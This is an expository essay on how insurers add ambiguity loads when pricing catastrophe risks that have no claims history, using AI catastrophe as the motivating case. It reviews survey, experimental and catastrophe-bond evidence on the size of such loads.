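# Ambiguity loading when pricing catastrophe risks with no loss data

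## What a catastrophe premium contains and what ambiguity adds

An ambiguity load is the extra premium an insurer charges because the probability of a loss is disputed or poorly known. Surveys of insurers have found such loads in quotes for floods, hurricanes, earthquakes and leaking underground tanks. The practice matters most for a catastrophe that has never produced a claim, because insurers have no loss record to settle the dispute. The main current case is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, such as an epidemic started with an AI system's help or the loss of control over a powerful system. An insurer who covers it must set the price from expert estimates that differ widely.

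### The parts of a premium

For most goods, the seller knows the production cost before setting the price. An insurer does not, because the main cost of a policy is the claims it may bring later. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries (the specialists who estimate insurance costs), presents a "fundamental insurance equation" in which the premium equals the sum of losses, the expense of handling claims, the expense of selling and running policies, and profit. The insurer uses expected losses in this equation, calculated by multiplying the size of each possible loss in the policy period by its probability and adding the results.

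Profit in this equation is mostly a payment for capital. Premiums may fall short of claims, so an insurer keeps a reserve of its owners' money to cover the shortfall, and the owners want a return on it. For an ordinary car policy this is a modest item. A catastrophe policy can demand a very large sum at once, and the capital behind it may cost more than the expected loss. It therefore helps to split off a capital load, the part of the premium that pays for the capital an insurer must hold against the policy. Leaving expenses aside, Dietz and Niehörster (2020), in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance*, write the premium for a new contract as:

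premium = expected loss + (yearly cost of capital × extra capital the contract requires)

Suppose a policy pays $10 million if a certain dam fails within the year, and every engineer puts the chance at 1%. The figures below are invented, but their proportions are plausible for a catastrophe.

| Part | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1% × $10 million | $100,000 |
| Expenses | commission, administration, claims handling | $30,000 |
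| Capital load | 6% × $2 million of extra capital | $120,000 |
| Further profit | whatever the market allows | $10,000 |
| Premium | | $260,000 |

The extra capital is less than the $10 million at stake because the insurer's existing reserve already covers many policies that will not all have claims at once. The price multiple, meaning the premium divided by the expected loss, is 2.6, even though nobody in this example disagrees about the risk.

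### What a claims record settles

The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988) defines a rate as an estimate of the expected value of future costs. Actuaries usually start with past claims, and the weight these should get depends on their credibility, meaning their predictive value. Credibility rises with the number of similar cases. If an insurer has seen 1,000 fires in 200,000 house-years, the yearly frequency is 0.5%, with a sampling error of about 3% of that figure. Actuaries must still adjust for inflation, changes in the law and changes in the mix of customers, but two of them working from this record should reach similar estimates. When one customer's history contains too little data, the Statement allows the actuary to use the experience of similar risks.

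Neither method works for a risk with no losses and no closely similar risks. Dividing zero losses by the number of years gives a frequency of zero and therefore a premium of zero, which no insurer would accept. Fackler (2014), in *Rating without data*, proposes replacing the zero with a small positive number before dividing. His conditions are that the estimate must never be zero, that it should be only slightly too high on average, and that a first loss should at most double the premium. His candidates for a record with no losses are 0.5, 0.89, 1 and 1.27, which meet these conditions to different degrees. After ten years without a loss, they give yearly frequencies of 5%, 8.9%, 10% and 12.7%.

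Fackler prices a catastrophe layer, the slice of loss between a starting point and a limit that one policy covers. His layer pays up to €100 million of losses above the first €50 million. Using the frequency of 8.9% and an average payment of €61.3 million, borrowed from market experience, he calculates a premium for expected losses of about €5.5 million. The lowest candidate frequency would give €3.1 million, and the highest €7.8 million. Fackler says the choice of frequency is partly a matter of business strategy, because an insurer who wants small price increases after a loss must accept a higher price before one.

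The method also assumes that the clean years resemble the coming year, which is not true for AI because the systems in use during those years were much weaker than the ones a new policy would cover. The record is also short. Four clean years, roughly the time since ChatGPT came out, would give a yearly frequency between 12.5% and 32%, and those numbers depend more on the shortness of the record than on the danger.

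The probability of a catastrophe can be uncertain even when there are many past losses. Dietz and Niehörster recall that several insurers failed after Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, mainly because they had relied on losses from the previous two decades. The Atlantic produced about 1.5 intense hurricanes a year between 1971 and 1991, compared with 2.2 a year over the longer period from 1944. Insurers then turned to computer models of storms and damage, but different models produce different estimates. Estimates of the insured loss from a Florida hurricane of a severity expected once in 250 years have ranged from $54 billion to $151 billion.

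### Known risk, imprecision and conflict

A known risk is a loss whose probability is agreed, usually because there is ample data. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probability itself, and it can take the form of imprecision or conflict. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the difference with two advisers asked how likely a major hurricane is to strike New Orleans in the next 50 years. If both say one half, the insurer faces a known risk. Under imprecision, they agree only on a range, such as a quarter to three quarters. Under conflict, one firmly says a quarter and the other firmly says three quarters.

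The midpoint is one half in all three cases, so an insurer who cared only about the average would charge the same each time. Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, had already tested the distinction on 78 French actuaries. Neither label fits AI catastrophe perfectly, because experts differ from one another and many of them would give a range if pressed. The insurer therefore faces conflicting ranges, a mixed case that Cabantous and colleagues mention and set aside.

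### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) gives the standard demonstration that people treat ambiguity differently from known risk. Urn I holds 100 red and black balls in a proportion the player does not know. Urn II holds exactly 50 red and 50 black. The player wins $100 for drawing a ball of the named colour and nothing otherwise.

Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. When asked to choose between the urns, most prefer to draw from Urn II if red wins, and they also prefer Urn II if black wins. No set of probabilities fits these answers. Preferring Urn II for red suggests that the player thinks red is less likely in Urn I than in Urn II, and so below 50%. Preferring it for black suggests the same about black. But every ball in Urn I is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

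A second version uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each pair they choose the bet whose chance they know (one third for red, two thirds for black or yellow). But the second pair only adds a prize for yellow to both bets in the first, which should not reverse the choice. These choices violate the sure-thing principle, a central axiom in Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice.

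This preference for the known chance is ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg collected his answers informally, by asking colleagues and others about hypothetical bets, and a minority preferred the unknown urn. He was impressed that many people, including Savage, kept to their choices after he had shown them the contradiction. Letting players see a small sample from Urn I, one red ball and one black, made them only somewhat less reluctant to use it. He attributed the behaviour to the quality of the information, including its "unanimity", and observed that ambiguity can be high even when information is plentiful, if opinion and evidence conflict. Ellsberg described people in this position as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates implied.

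Risk aversion cannot explain why players prefer the urn with the known mix of colours. A risk-averse player would take a sure $45 over an even chance of $100, whichever urn the ball came from. Both urns offer the same two outcomes, and a player who is indifferent between the colours has no reason to think a win less likely with one urn than with the other.

Suppose an insurer, who is on the paying side of such bets, charges $50 for a promise to pay $100 if a red ball is drawn from Urn II, and $55 for the same promise on Urn I. By symmetry, the price for black from Urn I is also $55. A customer who buys both policies on Urn I pays $110 and receives $100 whichever color is drawn, so the extra $10 cannot reflect a belief about what is in the urn.

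Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) apply both ideas to premiums in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*. In their example, a risk-averse insurer charges more to cover a 4% chance of losing $1,600 and a 6% chance of losing $600 than to cover a 10% chance of losing $1,000, although the expected loss is $100 either way. To isolate ambiguity, they fix the loss at $1,000 and vary only the evidence about its probability. In the first case, the probability is known to be 0.2. In the second, one expert says 0.1, another says 0.3, and the insurer trusts them equally. An ambiguity-averse insurer charges more in the second case, although the average probability is still 0.2.

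### Where AI catastrophe belongs

Crossing these two kinds of doubt gives Kunreuther and colleagues a classification of insurable risks, with their own examples in the cells.

| | Known loss | Uncertain loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Known probability** | Life, car | Playground accidents |
| **Ambiguous probability** | Satellites, new products | Earthquakes, underground storage tanks |

Playground accidents are frequent enough to count, but court awards for them can vary widely. A satellite has a definite price, but in 1993 insurers had little history from which to judge the chance of losing one. Leaks from buried fuel and chemical tanks gave insurers the most trouble. Few would cover them at all, because without regular inspection they could not judge the chance of a leak or the size of the liability.

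AI catastrophe belongs in the cell for ambiguous probability and uncertain loss, because its probability is ambiguous and the damage could range from one company's liabilities to losses beyond the means of the whole industry. The contract can make the insurer's loss more certain. A policy that pays a fixed $1 billion when a defined event occurs has a known loss, and a layer with a limit has a known maximum loss. But policy wording cannot remove the ambiguity about the probability.

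### The load itself

The ambiguity load is the premium an insurer quotes for an ambiguous risk minus the premium it would quote, with the same other policies on its books, for a known risk with the same expected loss and the same possible loss sizes. If the engineers in the dam example split evenly between 0.5% and 1.5%, the expected loss remains $100,000. If the quote then rises from $260,000 to $310,000, the load is $50,000.

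In a survey that Kunreuther and colleagues report, one actuary priced a $100,000 loss with an agreed probability of 35% by multiplying the two, and quoted $35,000. For the same loss with an ambiguous probability of 35%, the actuary multiplied by a further 1.25, wrote "Conf factor" beside it, and quoted $43,750, which includes an ambiguity load of $8,750.

How large is the load in insurers' quotes for hypothetical risks and in the real policies they sell? Can it be justified, or is 1.25 merely a habit? Dietz and Niehörster note that the economic rationale has had much less attention than the practice of loading, and that actuaries and underwriters (the staff who decide what to insure and at what price) seem to rely on rules of thumb.

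Other charges are easily mistaken for an ambiguity load. One comes from using a higher average of the experts' estimates. In the experiment by Cabantous and colleagues, the known risk had a probability of 1%, while the conflicting experts said 0.5% and 2%. The geometric mean of those two estimates (the square root of their product) is 1%, but the arithmetic mean is 1.25%. An insurer who used the arithmetic mean and had no aversion to ambiguity would charge 25% more than for the known risk, which is about the size of the loads the experiment found. The gap between the two means grows as the experts' estimates move further apart. For estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean is about five times the geometric mean, so anyone who reports an ambiguity load has to say which mean it is measured from.

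An ordinary capital load can also be mistaken for an ambiguity load, because it can be large even when nobody disputes the probability. The dam policy cost 2.6 times its expected loss before any engineer dissented, so a high price multiple for a catastrophe is not by itself evidence of ambiguity aversion. Capital belongs to the ambiguity load only to the extent that the insurer holds more of it because the estimates differ. The Casualty Actuarial Society makes a related distinction, putting a charge for random variation around expected costs in the profit provision and a charge for systematic variation of the estimated costs from the expected ones in a contingency provision. An ambiguity load could perhaps go in the contingency provision, but the Statement gives no method for sizing it, and without claims nobody can measure a systematic error.

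Experimenters try to remove the capital load by asking for a "pure premium", which excludes expenses and the cost of capital, but this may not work. Underwriters in the surveys that Kunreuther and colleagues describe quoted more than the expected loss even for known risks, possibly because they considered the rest of their portfolio despite the instructions.

The last charge that can be mistaken for an ambiguity loading is for customers who know more than the insurer. An AI developer has seen test results and security reports that an underwriter has not, and the developers most eager to buy cover may be those most at risk. Insurers call this adverse selection. It raises the expected loss among buyers, and disclosure or inspection can reduce it. Reinsurers, who insure other insurers, seem to treat this problem differently from disagreement among experts who have all seen the same evidence.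 In interviews by Kunreuther and colleagues, reinsurers tended to refuse a risk at any price if they suspected they lacked information that could make a difference. They would probably write the policy, perhaps at a higher price, if experts only disagreed about the probability. These findings were preliminary, and the interviews were held because only 9% of the reinsurance underwriters had answered the written survey.

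An ambiguity load can also enter the same premium more than once. An actuary may raise the expected loss estimate to allow for ambiguity, and an underwriter who mistakes the result for the expected loss may raise it again. A reinsurer's price may add a third load. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries and underwriters each record their adjustment separately, so the company can see what it is charging for.

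## How much insurers load for ambiguity in experiments

Most measurements of ambiguity loads come from surveys in which insurers price hypothetical risks. Researchers ask insurers to price the same risk twice, once with an agreed probability and once with a disputed one. They then divide the second price by the first, so a ratio of 1.25 means a load of 25%. The ratios range from about 1.2 to 10 across the surveys.

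### A warranty on 100,000 computers

The highest ratios come from a postal survey of North American actuaries that Hogarth and Kunreuther analysed in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (1992). They wrote to 1,165 members of the Casualty Actuarial Society and used the replies of 469, six of whom refused to quote a price. They asked each actuary to advise an imaginary computer maker on what to charge for a one-year warranty on a single component, which would cost $100 to repair and could fail at most once.

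Each actuary priced one of 24 versions of the question. The maker expected to sell 10,000 or 100,000 machines, and the chance of failure was 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Failures were either independent or perfectly correlated, meaning that if the component failed in one machine, it would fail in all of them. With perfect correlation and 100,000 machines, the maker would pay either nothing or $10 million, so these versions are the most like a catastrophe policy.

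In the known-risk versions, the experts had run tests and agreed on the probability. In the ambiguous versions, they disagreed considerably, and the actuary had no reason to be confident in the figure. Hogarth and Kunreuther still gave the same number as "your best estimate" so that both groups would start from the same probability.

Kunreuther and colleagues report the median answers for 100,000 machines as dollars of coverage per dollar of premium. At a 1% probability of failure, a premium equal to the expected loss buys $100 of coverage per dollar. When failures were perfectly correlated, the median actuary offered $82 of coverage per dollar of premium for a known risk and $9 for an ambiguous one. The table shows these medians as price multiples and loads.

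| Failures | Probability | Price multiple, known risk | Price multiple, ambiguous | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 1.1 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Independent | 1% | 1.05 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Independent | 10% | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.1% | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| Perfectly correlated | 1% | 1.2 | 11.1 | 9 |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2 |

Each median comes from only 14 to 22 actuaries, and the size of the load depends heavily on the choice of average. Hogarth and Kunreuther divided the expected loss by each quoted price and took the mean of the results. This keeps extreme quotes from dominating, because a price of 100 times the expected loss gives 0.01 and a price of 10 times gives 0.1. For the perfectly correlated 1% risk on 100,000 machines, the mean was 0.60 for a known risk and 0.20 for an ambiguous one, a ratio of 3, compared with 9 using medians.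 Across all the perfectly correlated versions, the ratios based on these means range from 1.3 to 3.

The two averages differ because the actuaries were divided. Half of those pricing the ambiguous 1% risk must have asked for about 11 times the expected loss or more, and the rest far less. With so few actuaries, a few different replies could have moved the median a long way. The evidence that a load exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size, since the overall difference between ambiguous and known risks would almost never arise by chance (p < 0.001).

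All six actuaries who refused to quote had received an ambiguous version, and for five of them the failures were also perfectly correlated. The averages exclude these six actuaries, although refusing to quote has the same effect as setting a price too high for any customer.

### Why the correlated load is hard to explain

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk, has no room for an ambiguity load when losses are perfectly correlated. Let A be the insurer's wealth, m the number of machines, r the premium per machine, L the loss per machine, p the probability of failure and U the value (utility) the insurer attaches to each level of wealth. The lowest acceptable premium makes the insurer indifferent between declining and accepting:

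U(A) = (1 − p) × U(A + mr) + p × U(A + mr − mL)

Suppose one expert says 0.5%, another says 1.5%, and the insurer trusts them equally. The insurer can work out the right-hand side for each expert and average the two results. Because p only multiplies the utilities, this gives the same answer as putting in 1%. The premium is therefore the same as for a known 1% risk, however much the insurer dislikes risk.

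When failures are independent, however, ambiguity about their probability raises the variance of the total loss without changing the average, and a risk-averse insurer should charge for that. In Hogarth and Kunreuther's example of two machines, one expert puts each machine's chance of failure at 0.1 and another puts it at 0.3. Compared with an agreed 0.2, the chance that both machines fail rises from 4% to 5% and the chance that neither fails rises from 64% to 65%.

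The effect is much larger with many machines. If experts agree that the chance of failure is 1%, a maker selling 100,000 machines can expect 1,000 failures, give or take about 30. If they are split between 0.5% and 1.5%, the maker should expect either about 500 failures or about 1,500. Expected utility theory can therefore justify a load on independent failures. The actuaries also loaded perfectly correlated failures and, judging by the medians, loaded them more.

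The survey's wording could explain the loadings without ambiguity aversion. An actuary who reads that experts disagree widely about a "best estimate" of 0.1% may take that number as the most likely value but think it more likely to be too low than too high, since the true probability could be far higher but at most 0.1 percentage points lower. Suppose the actuary thinks the best estimate is right nine times in ten and otherwise a hundred times too low, with the true probability capped at 100%. The average probability is then 1.09% where the survey gave 0.1%, 10.9% where it gave 1%, and 19% where it gave 10%. An insurer with no aversion to ambiguity would charge 10.9, 10.9 and 1.9 times the stated expected loss, close to the medians of 10, 11.1 and 2.5.

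Other assumptions would fit equally well, and the survey had no question about what average the actuaries had in mind. A higher average also cannot be the full explanation, because the ambiguous versions with independent failures described the same disagreement, and a higher average would have raised their expected loss by the same factor. The medians in those versions were only 5, 2 and 1.25 times the stated expected loss.

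Hogarth and Kunreuther mention another possible reason for the load, which they credit to Jeryl Mumpower. When insurers compete, the one with the lowest estimate tends to win the business, so the winner should suspect that its estimate was too low. The more the estimates vary, the larger the surcharge needed to guard against this "winner's curse". This is a sound reason for a load in a competitive market, but it does not apply to a manufacturer pricing its own warranty.

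### The actuaries' rules of thumb

Some actuaries wrote their reasoning on the questionnaire, and Hogarth and Kunreuther sorted 70 of these notes. Twenty actuaries calculated the expected loss and quoted it. Thirty calculated it and then gave a higher price without explanation. Fifteen multiplied the expected loss by a factor, and five added a multiple of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely losses vary.

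One actuary used a "Conf factor" of 1.25 as a multiplier. Another, facing an ambiguous 0.1% chance of a $100 loss, calculated an expected loss of 10 cents, noted "want 20% hedge" and quoted 12 cents. A third priced a $100,000 loss at two ambiguous probabilities. For 1%, this actuary multiplied the expected loss of $1,000 by 100/70 and rounded up to $1,450. For 65%, the actuary multiplied by 100/80 and quoted $81,250. An actuary would also normally divide by 0.7 to cover expenses and profit equal to 30% of the premium, so the 100/70 multiplier may not be purely an allowance for ambiguity.

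None of the notes derives its factor from the amount of disagreement. Hogarth and Kunreuther found no discussion in the actuarial literature of how large the multiplier should be, and little guidance on the multiple of the standard deviation. The multiples chosen by actuaries who used a standard deviation included 1, 0 and 10%. For an all-or-nothing loss with a 1% chance, the standard deviation is about ten times the expected loss, so a multiple of 1 gives a premium of about 11 times the expected loss, and a multiple of 10% gives about twice the expected loss. This method also gives no reason to load a single all-or-nothing loss for ambiguity, because the standard deviation depends only on the average probability, which disagreement does not change.

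The written multipliers, from 1.2 to 1.43, are far too small to produce the tenfold medians. The actuaries who quoted the highest prices may have been thinking about the insurer's survival. Several respondents complained that the questions left out how much the company could afford to lose, which matters for the capital load. In a follow-up exercise, five actuaries agreed to explain their prices. For a perfectly correlated, ambiguous 10% risk, one of them was concerned about the lack of spread, his lack of confidence in the probability, the risk of ruin and the reaction of directors, shareholders and regulators. He would either refuse the risk or want a premium "near 100 cents to the dollar", almost as much as the possible payout.

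### Underwriters and reinsurers

Underwriters loaded less for ambiguity. Kunreuther and colleagues approached 190 insurance companies and received 171 questionnaires from 43 of them. The main results concern a 1% chance of a $1 million loss from an unnamed peril, earthquake damage to a factory or a leak from an underground tank. Each underwriter priced the unnamed peril and one of the others, with the probability either agreed or disputed and the loss either known or somewhere between $0 and $2 million.

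The reinsurance survey used a probability of 0.5%, described a batch of defective products instead of the tank, and asked for the price of covering a layer of losses above a starting point. The ratios below compare average coverage per premium dollar with and without ambiguity.

| Respondents | Scenario | Ratio, known loss | Ratio, uncertain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters | Unnamed peril | 1.5 | 1.5 |
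| Underwriters | Earthquake | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Underwriters | Underground tank | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Reinsurers | Unnamed peril | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Reinsurers | Earthquake | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Reinsurers | Defective batch | 1.7 | 1.4 |

For the tank, which had an expected loss of $10,000, the underwriters' average answers imply a premium of $17,500 when the probability and the loss were both known. The premium rose to $27,000 when only the probability was disputed and to $24,400 when only the loss was uncertain. With both kinds of uncertainty it was $32,300, or 1.8 times the premium when both were known.

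Only 123 of 1,390 reinsurance underwriters replied, and because the researchers had promised anonymity, they could not check how the others differed. People who would never cover an ambiguous risk had little reason to spend time pricing one, so the true loads could be higher, though the data can't confirm this. The reinsurers' answers for the unnamed peril also look odd. For a known risk, they offered an average of $237 of coverage per premium dollar, when a premium equal to the expected loss would buy $200, so some of them must have quoted less than the expected loss, perhaps by mistake.

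### Conflict against imprecision

None of these surveys separated conflict from imprecision. Michael Smithson proposed in 1999 that people find conflicting messages more disturbing than vague messages that agree. His experiments, which used students and verbal statements, supported this, according to Gajdos and Vergnaud's *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*. In Cabantous's 2007 survey, 78 French actuaries charged more for ambiguous risks than for known ones, and more for conflict than for imprecision.

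A later American study only partly supports these results. In 2008, Cabantous and colleagues surveyed 80 people at US insurers online, about two thirds of them actuaries. The imaginary insurer in the survey covered 1,000 homes and would lose $100,000 for each one severely damaged. Two modelling firms gave it estimates of the yearly probability of such damage. Under known risk, both firms estimated 1%. Under imprecision, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%. Under conflict, one estimated 0.5% and the other 2%. Each respondent priced cover for fire, flood and hurricane, with a different one of these three kinds of information for each hazard.

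The average one-year premium was $1,281 for known risk, $1,596 for imprecision and $1,668 for conflict. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high quotes. The loads are 25% for imprecision and 30% for conflict, and both differ clearly from zero. The average premium for conflict was 4.5% higher than for imprecision, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45).

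Insurers charged 8.5% more for flood coverage and 13.9% more for hurricane coverage when risk estimates conflicted than when they were imprecise, but neither difference was statistically significant. For house fires, they charged 8.3% less when estimates conflicted, and that difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

Cabantous and colleagues had expected insurers to charge more under conflict than under imprecision because disagreement would make the advisers look incompetent. For fires, all the respondents thought both firms competent when the firms agreed on 1%, and 60% did when the firms disagreed. But fire was also the hazard for which insurers charged less under conflict than under imprecision, so lower trust in the advisers did not lead to a higher price.

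For hurricanes, 52% of respondents found something unusual in the estimates even when both firms gave the same precise figure. Insurers know that hurricane models differ, and disagreement did little to change their opinion of the modellers. There is even less data on AI catastrophe, so an underwriter would probably treat disagreement about it as normal.

### How much of the 25 to 30% is averaging

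The arithmetic mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which makes the expected loss per home $1,250 instead of $1,000. This difference alone could explain most of the load. If the respondents had marked up a known 1.25% risk in the same proportion as a known 1% risk, they would have charged $1,601. The table shows how far the ambiguous premiums differ from this benchmark.

| Hazard | Known risk, 1% | Benchmark for 1.25% | Imprecision | Conflict |
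|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,421 | $1,614 (+14%) | $1,479 (+4%) |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,678 | $1,620 (−3%) | $1,758 (+5%) |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,711 | $1,549 (−9%) | $1,765 (+3%) |
| All | $1,281 | $1,601 | $1,596 (0%) | $1,668 (+4%) |

On this measure, the load for imprecision disappears and the load for conflict shrinks to 4%. The respondents also priced a 20-year contract. Their premiums for it rose by 21% under imprecision and 24% under conflict, and both increases are smaller than averaging alone would produce.

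To check for this problem, Cabantous and colleagues subtracted the expected loss from each premium and compared the remainders, using the arithmetic mean for the ambiguous cases. But their accepted manuscript puts the expected loss for those cases at $1,125, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. It reports that premiums exceeded expected loss by an average of $632 for known risk, $982 for imprecision and $948 for conflict. With the correct figure, the average falls to $857 for imprecision and $823 for conflict. The journal version uses $1,250 and still reports significant differences from known risk for one-year contracts (p = 0.032 and 0.038), but none for 20-year contracts.

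After subtracting expected losses, the mean premium was $225 higher for imprecision and $191 higher for conflict than for known risk. The differences were very small as a proportion of expected loss. The mean premium was 1.63 times the expected loss for known risk, 1.69 times for imprecision and 1.66 times for conflict. Whether a load exists therefore depends on whether insurers would mark up a known 1.25% risk by the same dollar amount as a 1% risk or by the same percentage. The experiment could not test this because it did not include a known 1.25% risk. Most of the multipliers in the actuaries' notes were percentages, which favours the percentage comparison and so a smaller load.

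The medians are stronger evidence of an ambiguity load. The median one-year premium was $1,000 for known risk, exactly the expected loss, compared with $1,500 for imprecision and $1,925 for conflict. The last two are 20% and 54% above $1,250, the average of the estimates, so the typical respondent did more than average them, especially when the firms disagreed. An insurer would charge $1,925 if it gave 95% of the weight to the higher estimate and 5% to the lower.

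The medians and means can differ this much because a few respondents quoted very high prices even for the known risk. Those quotes raised the mean price for that risk to $1,632 and reduced how much ambiguity could add to it. Cabantous and colleagues did not report a statistical test of the medians. Their experiment is reasonable evidence that a typical insurer gives more weight to the higher estimate, but weak evidence for a standard load of 25 to 30%.

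### When one expert sounds certain

Conflict between advisers can also lower a judgement. *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) reports two experiments on how people combine two advisers' estimates of the probability of a loss. The estimates always extended ten percentage points either side of a midpoint. Around a midpoint of 30%, for example, both advisers might say 20 to 40%, or one might say 20% and the other 40%. For each pair of opinions, the researchers found the matching probability, meaning the probability, agreed on by both advisers, that the participant considered just as bad.

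When the advisers agreed on a range, participants moved towards fifty-fifty, treating unlikely losses as more likely than the midpoint and very likely losses as less likely. An insurer who thinks this way will overprice a rare catastrophe. When the advisers conflicted, participants moved away from fifty-fifty. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people give extra weight to an adviser who sounds certain, and answers to direct questions about beliefs in the second experiment support this explanation. If one adviser rules out a loss and the other puts it at 20%, people lean towards the one who is sure and treat the loss as less likely than the 10% midpoint.

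Some AI experts dismiss catastrophe outright, while others give it a substantial probability. An underwriter who reacted like these participants would give the dismissive experts too much weight, and might quote a lower premium when experts conflict than when they agree on a vague range with the same midpoint. Baillon and colleagues warn that advisers can exploit this by pretending to be certain.

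### Actuaries betting for real money

The insurers in these surveys lost nothing by quoting a high price. In *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti tested actuaries with real money at stake. They recruited 84 risk professionals at the International Congress of Actuaries in Berlin in 2018 and compared them with 125 students at Bocconi University in Milan. Participants chose a colour and bet on a card from a deck of red and black cards. A winning bet was worth €200 to an actuary and €20 to a student, although only one actuary in ten received a payment. The researchers then found the sure sum each participant considered as good as the bet.

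The actuaries, who had an average of 13 years' experience in the field, would on average give up 19.0% of the bet's value to have a half-red, half-black deck instead of one with an unknown mix of colours. The students would give up 19.1%, so the actuaries' experience had made no difference.

In another pair of bets, the card came from a deck that was either 25% red or 75% red, as if two experts disagreed about the odds. When the actuaries knew that the two decks were equally likely, they valued the bet only 2.3% below one on the simple half-and-half deck, a gap that could be chance given the number of comparisons. When they did not know how likely each deck was, they valued it 10.6% below. The students valued the two versions 13.6% and 18.1% below, respectively.

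The actuaries could evidently do the arithmetic of combining two possibilities, but they disliked not knowing how much weight each deserved. Bosetti concludes in *Risk Experts Are Just As Afraid of the Unknown As Everyone Else* that their aversion looks like a preference rather than a calculation error. That makes it harder to dismiss insurers' loads as bad mathematics, but a preference does not justify charging a customer more. The 19% also cannot be carried over to a premium, because the actuaries were betting for personal winnings at roughly even odds, whereas a catastrophe insurer prices rare losses with the company's money.

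Real decisions could produce larger or smaller loads than hypothetical ones. Kunreuther and colleagues cite experiments in which people avoided ambiguity more when others would scrutinise their choices. Underwriters have to defend a real price to colleagues, but not an answer to an anonymous questionnaire, so their real loads could be larger. The risk of losing a real customer to a cheaper rival could make them smaller.

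Survey design may also affect the loads. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that ambiguity aversion seemed to disappear when people judged a vague bet alone, without a clear one to compare it with. The underwriters and the US insurers of 2008 priced both known and ambiguous risks, which could have inflated their loads. The warranty survey is some evidence against this, because each actuary priced only one version of the warranty and the loads were still large. However, the same booklet contained other scenarios, which could have served as a comparison.

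### Fourfold disagreement and hundredfold disagreement

The higher estimate in the 2008 experiment was four times the lower one. The warranty, underwriter and reinsurer surveys mentioned disagreement without giving a range. Estimates of AI catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude, and the choice of rule matters far more when the gap is that wide.

An insurer could follow either of two rules that the evidence suggests. The first multiplies the arithmetic mean of the estimates by 1.25, like the actuary with the "Conf factor". The second gives 95% of the weight to the highest estimate and 5% to the lowest, which reproduces the median quote for conflict in 2008. For estimates of 0.5% and 2%, the first rule prices the risk at a probability of 1.56% and the second at 1.93%, which is less than a quarter higher.

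Suppose that nine experts put the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and a tenth puts it at 1%. For a policy that pays $100 million, an insurer who multiplies the mean estimate by 1.25 charges about $136,000 before expenses and capital, while one who relies on the highest estimate charges about $950,000.

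## How much insurers load for ambiguity in real markets

Sellers risk their own money when they set real premiums, so these premiums ought to be better evidence of ambiguity loads than survey answers. Investors have charged more than nine times the expected loss to cover hurricane damage, but insurers have at times covered terrorism and pandemic lockdowns without charging for it. Disagreement about probabilities probably explains some of the high prices, but a market price combines any charge for that disagreement with everything else the seller charges for.

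### Why the price alone does not show the load

The imaginary dam policy cost $260,000 when the engineers agreed and $310,000 when they were split. Even with full agreement, the price would rise to $310,000 if the yearly cost of capital went up from 6% to 8.5%, as it might after a disaster elsewhere depleted insurers' reserves. An outsider who sees only the final price can't tell whether the extra $50,000 is for ambiguity or for capital.

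The price also rises if the loss would tend to coincide with the insurer's other large claims, because the insurer must then hold more capital. A reinsurer with few rivals can charge more than its costs. An insurer that suspects its customers know more about the danger than it does will also charge more.

To isolate the ambiguity load, a researcher would need two policies with the same limit and expected loss, sold by the same insurer on the same day. The policies would have to be equally correlated with the insurer's other business, and neither customer could have private information. Experts would have to agree on the probability of a loss for one policy, and disagree for the other while giving the same average. A cyber bond and a hurricane bond with equal expected losses, sold to the same investors in the same month, would come fairly close. But those investors might already hold many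 hurricane bonds and demand a higher return on another, in which case the comparison would understate the ambiguity load on the cyber bond.

### Catastrophe bonds and reinsurance

Investors in a catastrophe bond act as reinsurers. They put up money that pays the insurer's claims if a specified disaster happens, and otherwise they get it back with interest. A modelling firm estimates the expected loss, so the price multiple is easy to calculate.

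*The Market for Catastrophe Risk* (Froot, 1999) examined an early catastrophe bond, issued in 1997 for the insurer USAA. The bond covered 80% of USAA's losses between $1 billion and $1.5 billion from a single hurricane. A modelling firm put the expected loss at 0.63% of the money at risk. Investors received 5.76% on top of a standard interest rate, or 9.1 times the expected loss. Within days, that extra yield fell to about 4.5% in trading, roughly seven times the expected loss. The hurricane risk had presumably not changed, so some of the opening price was probably the cost of selling an unfamiliar security.

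If the model used to estimate a bond's expected loss is disputed, the multiple of that loss the bond pays is also open to dispute. USAA's bonds of 1998 and 1999 paid about eight times the expected loss. By 1999 the modelling firm had changed its model and cut its estimate of that loss to 0.44%, even though USAA was insuring slightly more property than in 1997. Froot estimates that the extra property alone would have raised the expected loss by about 5%. If the 1997 estimate had risen by that much, the 1999 price would have been about 5.5 times the expected loss instead of 8.3.

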